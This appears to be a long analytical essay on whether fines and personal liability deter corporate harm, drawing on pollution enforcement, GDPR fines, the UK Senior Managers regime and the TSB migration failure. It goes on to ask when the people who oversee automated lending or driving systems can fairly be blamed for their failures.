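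The share of prosecutions involving repeat offenders rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and 50% in 2015. Some of the increase may come from a change in whom prosecutors charged. After the financial crisis they turned to big banks, which are the companies most likely to have an earlier case on file. Big banks paid nearly $7 billion of the $9 billion in corporate penalties in 2015.

In 2012 the British bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle an American criminal case over money laundering for drug cartels. It later settled two more, one over fraud in currency trading and another, in 2019, over helping clients evade tax. These offences took place in different parts of a very large business, so the bank may have repaired its money-laundering controls without improving anything on the trading floor. Similarly, a fine for careless loan refusals might improve a bank's loans department but leave its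 AI-assisted fraud checks unchanged.

### What 58 studies found together

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 measured effects from 58 studies of corporate crime. It sorted government measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Neither laws nor punitive sanctions had a significant deterrent effect on companies when used alone. Regulatory policy did, though not in every type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

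The result for punitive sanctions is weaker evidence against fines than it may sound, because an average that is statistically indistinguishable from zero can include sanctions that work in one industry and fail in another. The studies also covered very different offences and varied in quality. The evaluation organisation 3ie gives the review a confidence rating of "low", and the criminologist John Braithwaite, in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), praised its diligence but noted limits in the studies behind most of its tests. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend consistent inspections with some cooperation or education for the industry, preferably as part of a mixture of measures.

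### Fines on paper mills

The best evidence that company fines work comes from pollution control, where plants are also inspected regularly. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed research that mostly concerned American plants. It found consistently that inspections and penalties reduced later violations, both at the plants inspected or penalized and at other plants, and that total emissions fell too.

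*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit that limited its discharges into rivers and reported its actual discharges every month. In a typical month, a little over 2% of mills exceeded their limits. One additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

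The effect on other mills makes it unlikely that the fined mill was merely recovering from a bad year. Further support comes from a study of 521 factories around three cities, described in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Inspections improved compliance at nearby plants, but only those in the same state. A local recession or a change in technology should have affected plants on both sides of the border, whereas a regulator's reputation affects plants in its own state, because those across the border mostly answer to a different agency.

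That reputation fades. In the study of paper mills, the reduction in violations shrank from 67% in the first year after a fine to about 27% in the second. Regulators therefore have to keep issuing fines to maintain it. But Dela Cruz and Shahbaz (2026) report that American regulators took a record low number of new severe enforcement actions against banks in 2025 and ended 62 existing ones.

Plant managers seem to treat a competitor's fine mainly as a reminder. In a survey of 233 firms that Shimshack describes, 89% could recall a penalty against another company and 63% had taken some environmental action after hearing of one. In follow-up interviews, managers often knew the offence but not the amount of the fine. Raising fines does reduce violations, but perhaps not in proportion. When maximum penalties for hazardous-waste violations rose ten- to twentyfold, the probability of a violation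 fell by about 15%.

The fines were also only part of what enforcement cost the polluters. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) reports that in 2011 federal enforcement led to $168 million in fines and required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control. A lender might likewise worry less about a fine than about an order to reopen 50,000 refused applications.

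### Why the mills were easier to deter

Violations came to light faster at the mills than at banks. Each mill measured its own discharges monthly against a numerical limit, so the regulator didn't have to wait for a victim to complain. Inspectors visited each mill about 1.1 times a year on average. The mills dealt with the same agency for years, which gave them repeated chances to learn how strict it was. Managers could also control whether a mill complied. Shimshack and Ward describe truly accidental violations as unusual at a well-maintained plant.

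Mills could have lied in their reports. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present and found no significant difference. They also expect the reports to be honest because employees could go to prison for deliberate misreporting. The best evidence for company fines therefore comes from a system in which individual liability discouraged false reports, and nobody has shown that the fines would have worked as well without it.

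A fine can also add nothing when a company is already closely supervised. Shimshack cites a study of 17 nuclear power companies in which safety sanctions had no detectable effect on the sanctioned company or on others. Each plant already had a resident inspector, and other inspectors visited more than once a month. Workplace safety inspections in the United States became less effective over time, reducing injuries by about 19% in the early 1980s, 11% around 1990 and only 1% between 1992 and 1998, although inspections that ended in a penalty had a larger effect than those that did not.

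### Data-protection fines on technology companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, has led to the largest recent use of fines against technology companies. By January 2026, European regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in fines under it, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). Ireland's regulator imposed more than half of that, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

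Ireland has collected €20 million, or 0.5%, of the roughly €4.04 billion in fines imposed by its Data Protection Commission, according to *Fines*, a running list that the regulator last updated in April 2026. Most of the money collected came from a single €17 million fine on Meta. Every other fine above €1 million was under appeal, including a €225 million fine on WhatsApp from August 2021. Smaller organisations, such as a credit union that owed €5,000, have mostly paid.

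The delay in collecting these fines is due to legal procedure, not insolvency. Under Irish law, a data-protection fine becomes payable only once a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection. Foxe reports in *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines* that many of the cases were waiting for the EU's Court of Justice to rule on a dispute involving WhatsApp, and that the regulator considered none of the fines uncollectable.

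Delay and the chance of cancellation still weaken the threat of a fine. Suppose a company expects to pay €100 million in five years, sees a one-in-three chance that a court will cancel the fine, and discounts future money at 8% a year. For that company, the threat is equivalent to a certain fine of about €45 million today. In March 2026, for example, a court in Luxembourg set aside a €746 million fine imposed on Amazon in 2021 and sent the case back to the regulator (CMS, 2026).

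Companies changed some of their behaviour after the law took effect. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compared websites that the law covered with websites it did not, and estimated that the law removed about four trackers (pieces of code that record what visitors do) per publisher. But *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of such research, describes the structure of the tracking industry as largely unaffected, and notes that the law may have helped the biggest companies increase their share of it.

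These studies measure the effect of the law as a whole. Publishers may have removed trackers because they feared a fine, because their lawyers told them to, or because customers had started asking questions. The first Irish fine above €1 million came more than three years after the law took effect, so the early changes can't have been a response to the large fines. Fear of future fines, a form of general deterrence, may have contributed. How much the large fines have added is unknown. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* contrasts the companies that appeal with Vodafone, which cooperated, improved its processes and paid.

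### Whether a regulator could treat refusals like discharges

Company fines have worked best where the regulator routinely learns of violations, the rule sets a clear limit that the company can stay within, and penalties are frequent and prompt enough for other companies to notice. AI-assisted decisions currently meet few of these conditions. A lender's system records every refusal, but not whether the refusal was wrong, and no permit limits the number of wrongful refusals. Regulators depend heavily on complaints, but applicants rarely learn that a refusal was wrong. The Irish data-protection regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), which leaves little time for visiting companies that nobody has complained about.

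A law could require lenders to recheck a random sample of refusals each month and report the share that were wrong, as the mills reported their discharges. If a lender's true error rate were 5%, a sample of 400 files would usually give a figure within about two percentage points of that. Small lenders would need to pool several months of refusals to get a usable figure. Because every lender would have to recheck, none could avoid producing evidence against itself by choosing not to look, which is the problem Arlen and Kraakman identified with strict corporate liability.

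The comparison with a mill is weakest on measurement. A laboratory can test a water sample, but two experienced credit officers may disagree about whether a refusal was wrong. The lender would choose who rechecked the files, and a lenient checker would lower the reported error rate without helping any applicants. Inspectors could recheck some of the files to catch this. They would also need someone at the lender to answer personally for the figures, as the mills' employees did for theirs.

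## What holding senior managers personally accountable has achieved

Since March 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required British banks to name the person who answers for each important part of their business. The regime is a response to the 2008 financial crisis, after which regulators mostly fined banks rather than the people who ran them. *When the music stops* (Oliveira, Walters and Zamil, 2023) puts the fines paid by the world's largest financial institutions between 2009 and 2020 at about $394 billion. It adds that executives found it much easier to agree to fines that shareholders would pay.

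Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), a parliamentary commission had concluded that senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or saying a committee was responsible. The regime is meant to remove both excuses.

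### From a job title to a sanction

The regime starts with a list of senior posts, such as chief executive, head of finance, head of operations and chair of the risk committee. A regulator normally has to approve candidates before they take up these posts. In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications to the PRA, which approved 1,146. Firms withdrew 98. By then the PRA had never formally rejected anyone, since firms can withdraw an application before it decides.

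Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm must assign certain duties, including oversight of outsourcing and whistleblowing, and draw up a map showing how the statements fit together. When something goes wrong in the loans department, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that department.

The statement matters most for the duty of responsibility. Under this duty, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule and the manager was responsible for the activity concerned but failed to take the steps that someone in that post could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach. Regulators can also use a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the law.

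Managers answer more for their process than for the outcome, because a manager who took reasonable steps is not liable, however bad the result. This is a negligence rule, which Polinsky and Shavell preferred for employees. There is no fixed checklist for reasonable steps, but according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the regulator considers how long a manager had been in the post and how much time there was to act. A manager may delegate work but must take reasonable steps in doing so, and remains responsible for it.

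The sanctions include a public reprimand, a fine, restrictions on the manager's approval and a ban from the industry. FCA rules forbid firms from paying an employee's FCA fine. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years, but a lawyer quoted in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* expected people to see this offence largely as a political move.

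Employers must certify every year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their work. Firms hiring for senior or certified posts must also obtain references covering the previous six years. A banker who loses a job for misconduct may therefore struggle to find a similar one, which gives dismissal some of the effect of a ban.

### Who has to prove what

Under the original, harsher plan, if a bank broke a rule, the law would have presumed the responsible manager guilty of misconduct unless the manager could show that they had taken reasonable steps. *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability*, by Yonge, Howse and Harding, describes how the government dropped this presumption in October 2015, five months before the regime began. The regulator now has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

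The burden of proof matters when the records don't show clearly what the manager did. Suppose a careless manager's department breaks a rule in 10% of years and a careful manager's in 4%, and the records are clear in 60% of cases. If the regulator bears the burden, the careless manager faces a 6% yearly risk of a sanction and the careful one faces none. If the manager bears it, the risks are 10% and 1.6%. Taking care then lowers the risk by 8.4 percentage points instead of 6, so the original plan to put the burden on managers would have deterred carelessness more strongly. It would also have punished some careful managers because their records were unclear.

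The choice of rule also affects record-keeping. Under the alternative, a careful manager could have removed the 1.6% risk by documenting every decision. The rule Parliament adopted benefits a careless manager who leaves little evidence.

### The 2026 reforms

In April 2026 the regulators began to reduce the regime's paperwork. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) gives a firm with an unexpected vacancy 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, where previously it had to obtain approval within 12 weeks. Firms can also take up to six months to submit changes to statements of responsibilities. From July, they no longer had to issue several certificates to one person for overlapping roles.

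Larger changes require legislation. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes removing from statute both the certification of less senior staff and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities. The regulators could replace these with their own requirements. The paper also proposes letting firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments without seeking approval first. The stated aim is to halve the regime's burden on firms. The government introduced the bill in the House of Lords in May 2026, and it had reached committee stage by July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

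Firms told the Treasury that annual certification required thousands of assessments with little clear benefit, while a minority of respondents feared that removing it would weaken accountability. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* gave a similar warning about letting firms appoint managers by notifying the regulator instead of seeking its approval. These managers would have the same duties as approved managers, so the proposals mainly relax the vetting. The proposals could also weaken enforcement if the new rules let statements of responsibilities become vague or out of date, because the regulator would first have to establish who was in charge.

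Fines on individuals may rise. According to *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals* (Umesh, 2026), the FCA proposed changing its penalty rules after tribunal decisions forced it to reduce some sanctions, including one on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays.

### TSB's failed migration

The clearest example of the reasonable-steps standard comes from a computer failure at TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers. TSB had separated from Lloyds in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds's computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would design, build and operate.

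Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the migration programme and for the relationship with the supplier, SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in October 2015. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank's services.

TSB planned to switch over in November 2017, but the work was late. Abarca played a major part in postponing the switch, and the new plan heavily emphasised testing. The programme soon fell behind again, and TSB departed from important parts of the testing plan to stay on schedule. Some services already moved to the new platform were having problems.

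On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying on assurances from its own suppliers. Those assurances contained caveats, and some had not yet arrived. TSB's board did not receive the letter. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that the board could rely on SABIS's confirmation.

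The switch took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The customers' data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and technology in the branches failed too. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and normal service did not fully return until December. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in compensation.

The direct causes were faults in configuration, capacity and coding, but the PRA fined Abarca for how he had supervised the supplier. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), he should have ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the job after the early services ran into trouble, and considered what those problems meant for the services still to move. He should also have obtained evidence that SABIS and its suppliers had finished their preparations, since much of the letter described what they expected to happen.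 And he should have found out whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances before passing them on.

The PRA concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. He had accepted someone else's conclusion instead of checking it. A head of lending could make the same mistake by accepting a vendor's letter saying that its credit model works.

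| | TSB | Carlos Abarca |
|---|---|---|
| Date of fine | 20 December 2022 | 13 April 2023 |
| Time since the migration | 4 years 8 months | Just under 5 years |
| PRA fine before settlement discount | £27 million | £116,600 |
| PRA fine after 30% discount | £18.9 million | £81,620 |
| Total from both regulators | £48.65 million | £81,620 |

The bank's total fine was almost 600 times as large as Abarca's, but his was substantial relative to his means. The PRA took 15% of his £777,357 income for the tax year before the failure, then applied the discount for settling early, which reduced the fine to about five and a half weeks of his gross pay. It considered increasing the fine for deterrence but decided this was unnecessary.

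The fine alone would give a manager in his position only a weak reason to take more care. If better supervision lowered the risk of such a fine by ten percentage points, that reduction would be worth about £8,200, roughly half a week of Abarca's pay. Most of the threat must have come from the investigation, the publicity and the possible damage to his career. The size of the fine on TSB gave its shareholders a much stronger reason to want careful supervision, but both penalties came long after the failure, and Abarca had left his senior management post in August 2019.

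### How often regulators have acted

Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023) identifies Abarca's case as the first of its kind, seven years after the regime began. The regime's first fine on a senior manager came in 2018, when the two regulators fined Staley £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower while he ran Barclays. That case concerned his own actions, which are easier to prove than a failure to supervise.

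The case counts cover different periods and overlap. In the first four and a half years of the regime, the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* counted 68 investigations from 2017 to 2024 and two people given final notices, which impose a sanction. The PRA had separately opened investigations into 26 individuals by late 2020, though the cases it had brought by then mostly concerned pre-regime standards.

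PRA-regulated firms alone had about 7,850 senior posts in 2020. Even if both of the FCA's final notices had come from those firms, the rate would be one notice for about every 27,000 years served in those posts. The FCA also covers tens of thousands of smaller firms, so the actual rate was lower.

The FCA has become more active since. The law firm Ashurst obtained figures showing that the FCA opened investigations into seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, in the nine months to July 2025. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine the chief executive of BancTrust, a small investment bank, £99,600 for failing to disclose information to regulators. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* reports that he referred the decision to a tribunal.

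The small number of sanctions could mean that managers have become careful or that regulators struggle to prove cases. A comparison of the regimes in Britain, Australia and Singapore by Oliveira and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. They say the main difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable steps and how far to blame an executive who was not directly responsible for the failure. American paper mills became less careful again within two years of a fine in their state, which suggests that a threat seldom carried out may also lose its effect on bankers.

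The PRA replies that it uses the regime mainly for supervision. When it tells a bank to fix a problem, it increasingly asks which senior manager will make sure that happens. In 2019, about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Problems may well get fixed sooner when a manager is named, but counting fines would not measure that effect.

### What British managers report

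In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, 94% of the senior managers who responded and 96% of the firms said that the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered fewer than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulates. This is a minor problem, since 120 well-chosen firms could represent the rest. It is more serious that the PRA asked people whose careers depend on its approval whether its rules were working, and the PRA itself advises caution about the answers.

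The evaluation's other evidence is less favourable to the regime. Firms must notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, but the PRA received only 16 notifications about senior managers in about four and a half years. Banks and insurers cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not show that the regime had added anything to its earlier rules on pay.

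A separate survey asked bank staff whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Staff have less reason than their managers to praise the regime, so their answers are better evidence. But more firms joined the survey over those years, and something other than the regime may have caused the rise.

Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry for *Accountability in UK Financial Services*. Some described more conscientious decisions and clearer records of how managers had reached them. Others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risk to protect themselves. Lerner and Tetlock's research on accountability would predict both reactions.

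*SMCR evolution and reform*, a report by the banking trade association UK Finance, drew on almost 60 senior managers at more than 25 institutions. According to Mondaq, it found that banks had become more cautious about taking risks. For customers, this could mean fewer reckless loans, or more refusals of sound applicants whose cases look hard to justify on paper.

Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally saw little of the widely expected harm to recruitment, and they did not support reports that candidates demanded extra pay for the risk. When the regime launched in 2016, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* had reported that some bankers were turning down senior posts or playing down their own importance. If candidates aren't demanding extra pay, it may be because managers don't expect to be punished.

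The interviewees disagreed about whether the shortage of sanctions was a failure. Hickman had concluded earlier, in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (2022), that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were holding the regime back.

All of this evidence is about diligence, and most of it is self-reported. Better records and longer meetings are useful only if they lead to fewer failed computer systems, mistreated customers or bank losses. TSB's migration failed even though its managers had a risk register, a revised plan and written assurances.

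Britain introduced the regime in stages, so researchers could estimate its effect on harm by comparing changes in upheld complaints or compensation at banks with changes at firms that had not yet joined. Banks joined in March 2016, insurers fully in December 2018, and most other financial firms a year later. The comparison would be imperfect, because insurers already had a similar interim regime and banks were going through other reforms, but it would be more informative than another survey of managers.

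### Australia's regime for bank executives

Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime in mid-2018, with similar statements of responsibility and a similar reasonable-steps standard. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews across 15 organisations with accountable executives and people who reported to them. They found that the regime made executives feel more accountable, and that those who felt more accountable managed risks more actively and carefully.

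This study is stronger than the PRA's survey because independent researchers asked the questions and examined how the regime might change behaviour. But as with the pilots who felt accountable and checked more, conscientiousness may explain why some executives both feel more accountable and take more care, whatever the law requires.

*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports that interviewees found committees less prone to groupthink once members knew that a particular person would answer for the decision, and that senior managers consulted their risk and compliance staff more. The most common complaint was the work of documenting reasonable steps. Interviewees reported little of the fear or recruitment difficulty that critics had predicted. Banks that adopted the regime enthusiastically benefited more than those that did the minimum, so even a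 mandatory regime may have its largest effect where managers already wanted to improve.

The regime's effect is hard to isolate because it arrived while a public inquiry was exposing misconduct across Australian finance. After a money-laundering scandal at the bank Westpac in late 2019, for instance, other banks reviewed their controls and spent more on them. Canestrari-Soh attributes part of this response to executives fearing for themselves after Westpac's chief executive and chairman left, but a bank worried only about a corporate fine would have had reason to do the same. By February 2021 the regulator had brought no cases under the regime, and Canestrari-Soh warned that its effect might fade as memories of the scandals did.

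### Two American laws

American law has a harsher form of managerial liability for food and medicines. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of a minor crime for a violation they neither committed nor knew about, if they had the authority to prevent or correct it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in United States v. Park. John Park ran a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rodents in one of its warehouses. He said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted, but the court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250.

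An executive can escape liability by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation, which is a much narrower defence than having taken reasonable steps. Penalties have occasionally been severe. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an egg producer, Austin and Peter DeCoster, to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak that made thousands of people ill. Such sentences show that the law can be enforced against senior executives, but not whether other producers' eggs became safer, which is hard to study because prosecutions are so rare.

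The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify its accounts personally. Wilfully certifying a false report can bring a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. The certificate covers the whole company, unlike a reviewer's approval of one case. The officers also find it harder to plead ignorance, because they must state that they have evaluated the controls that produce the figures.

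It is still hard to prove that an executive knew the figures were false. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. He was acquitted in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to a fraud of about $2.7 billion.

Research on company accounts suggests that managers partly switched from one way of distorting profits to another. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that manipulation through accounting estimates fell after the Act, but companies did more to meet their targets by changing how they ran the business, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods are harder for an auditor to challenge and can cost shareholders more. Certification may have had little to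 do with either change, because the Act also tightened auditing and internal controls, and Enron's collapse had caused widespread alarm.

Anyone who measured only accounting estimates would have concluded that the Act had made companies report their profits more honestly. Similarly, a senior manager who is accountable for the number of complaints about loan refusals could reduce that number by making it harder to complain.

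### Bankers with more and less to lose

The strongest evidence that personal exposure reduces harm comes from nineteenth-century New England. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks between 1867 and 1880 whose managers differed in how much of their household's wealth was at risk. If a national bank failed, its shareholders, including its managers, could lose their investment and also have to pay up to the face value of their shares.

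Marriage law determined how much creditors could take from a banker's household. Under the old rules, much of a wife's property passed to her husband when they married, so his creditors could claim it. During the nineteenth century, the New England states changed their laws to protect wives' property, which limited the liability of bankers who married afterwards. Two bankers in the same town could therefore lose different amounts from the same bank failure because one had married before the change and the other after.

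Banks run by men who had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, and were more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing loans that borrowers could not repay. They also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression that began in 1873. Unlike the surveys of modern managers, the study measured both conduct and the losses that followed.

Bankers who married later were often younger, and young men might run riskier banks under any law. But the states changed their laws at different times, which helps separate the effect of the law from the effect of age. The difference between the banks was also largest where the wife was relatively wealthy, as expected if protecting her property caused it. The researchers found no evidence that the riskier banks brought more investment to their counties, so the caution of the more exposed bankers did not visibly harm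 the local economy.

A New England banker's liability was much simpler than a modern senior manager's. He was liable if his bank failed, no regulator had to prove that he had neglected reasonable steps, and he could lose a large part of what his family owned. The study therefore supports personal liability that is large and hard to escape, but it provides much less evidence about the effect of a fine of a few weeks' pay that may or may not be imposed five years later.

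This kind of harm also hurt the banker himself. A bad loan could ruin him, but turning away a sound borrower lost him only some interest. Exposing a lender's managers to its losses could therefore make the lender safer but wrongful refusals more common. To protect applicants, the law would also have to hold managers accountable for those refusals.

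## When the named person cannot control the outcome

A New England banker who feared for the family's property could lend more carefully. Personal liability prevents harm only when the person held liable can respond in some such way. Taking care is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected sanction by more than the effort and expense it requires, so no sanction is large enough to encourage it when care does not change the chance of harm.

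Suppose extra checks would take a loan officer £500 worth of effort a year and lower the yearly chance of a sanction from 5% to 4.9%, because nearly all the errors come from a model the officer cannot inspect. The sanction would have to exceed £500,000 to make the checks worthwhile for the officer. At that level, an officer who made the checks would still face an expected loss of £24,500 a year for errors that nobody in that job could have stopped.

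### Four checks for control

To have had control over an error, a person needed information that would have revealed it, time to act, authority to stop or alter the system, and the competence to recognise the problem. Lacking any one of these is enough to remove control. A typical lender that buys its credit model from a supplier might look like this:

| | Loan officer | Head of lending | Supplier |
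|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sees one file and a score | Can demand error rates, complaints and samples of refusals | Knows how it built and tested the model, but rarely sees what happens to applicants |
| Time | Minutes per file | Weeks before launch and between reviews | Months before release, none during a decision |
| Authority | Can reject one output | Can suspend the system and change staffing or targets | Can change the model, but not how the lender uses it |
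| Competence | Can judge a payslip, but not a model | Can judge lending policy, with technical advice on the model | Can test the model, but may not know the lender's customers |

The answers also depend on the type of error. If the software misreads a payslip that is in the file, an officer with ten minutes to spare passes all four checks. If the model understates the income of every self-employed applicant, each refusal may look reasonable to the officer. The head of lending could find the pattern by comparing refusal rates, and the supplier could have found it before selling the model.

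A head of lending who never asked for those rates lacks the information by choice. The checks therefore have to cover information a person could have obtained with reasonable effort. Otherwise, managers could escape liability by staying ignorant.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, cite a similar list of conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system, have the power to intervene, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, and share the aims of the oversight. The threat of a sanction may strengthen an overseer's self-control and commitment to those aims, but it cannot provide understanding or power that their employer has withheld.

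### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

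One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators used instead was wrong. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they had acted on false information, and managers had put up with a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks.

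The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, had more control. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. They had over four minutes and full authority to recover, and the correct manoeuvre was basic. But two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft instead of flying by hand, and the stall warning stopped at the steepest angles, then sounded again whenever they lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

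Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its operators could not see. Investigators had months to trace the fault before the accidents became widely known, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish expects crumple zones, where operators take the blame for failures they could not control, mainly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident and where the machine did what its designers intended. She studies how the public assigns blame, not how courts do, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed in this way.

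Experiments suggest that people tend to blame a person who could not control the outcome, though not always. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports that people held drivers responsible even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), participants blamed the supervisor more, and everyone else connected with the AI less, when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. An organisation may therefore deflect blame from itself by appointing a reviewer, even if the reviewer cannot change the outcome.

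By contrast, in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found across three studies that their 628 participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

### How observers judge the person at the controls

Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, measured how far outsiders misjudge a person's contribution. They define a person's share of responsibility for decisions made with a system as

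responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's decision, Y is the system's advice and H measures uncertainty. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will decide, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the advice is known. Someone who always follows the advice scores 0%, and someone who ignores it scores 100%.

In an experiment with thirty pairs of engineering students, one student in each pair sorted factory items into sound and defective with the help of an alarm while the other watched. One alarm was about as accurate as the students, and another was much more accurate. A student who made the best use of the alarms would have had 69% of the responsibility with the weaker alarm and 12% with the better one. The students actually had 81% and 49%, because they trusted their own judgement too much, especially when the alarm was better than they were.

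Afterwards, everyone rated the active student's responsibility on a seven-point scale. The students who had done the task rated it 4.5 with the weaker alarm and 2.5 with the better one. The observers' ratings fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. Observers made too little allowance for the quality of the system, though they did not assign more responsibility overall. In an earlier study of a factory control room by the same researchers, managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. A manager with a very accurate credit model may likewise praise or blame reviewers for results they barely influenced.

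However, the formula cannot determine who deserves blame, because it measures the influence a person had, and fair blame depends on the influence they could have had. A reviewer who approves every output without reading it scores 0%, the same as one who rightly defers to an excellent system.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

That difference was central to the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

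| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a fifth of a second later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
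| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether. Otherwise, it relied on the driver.

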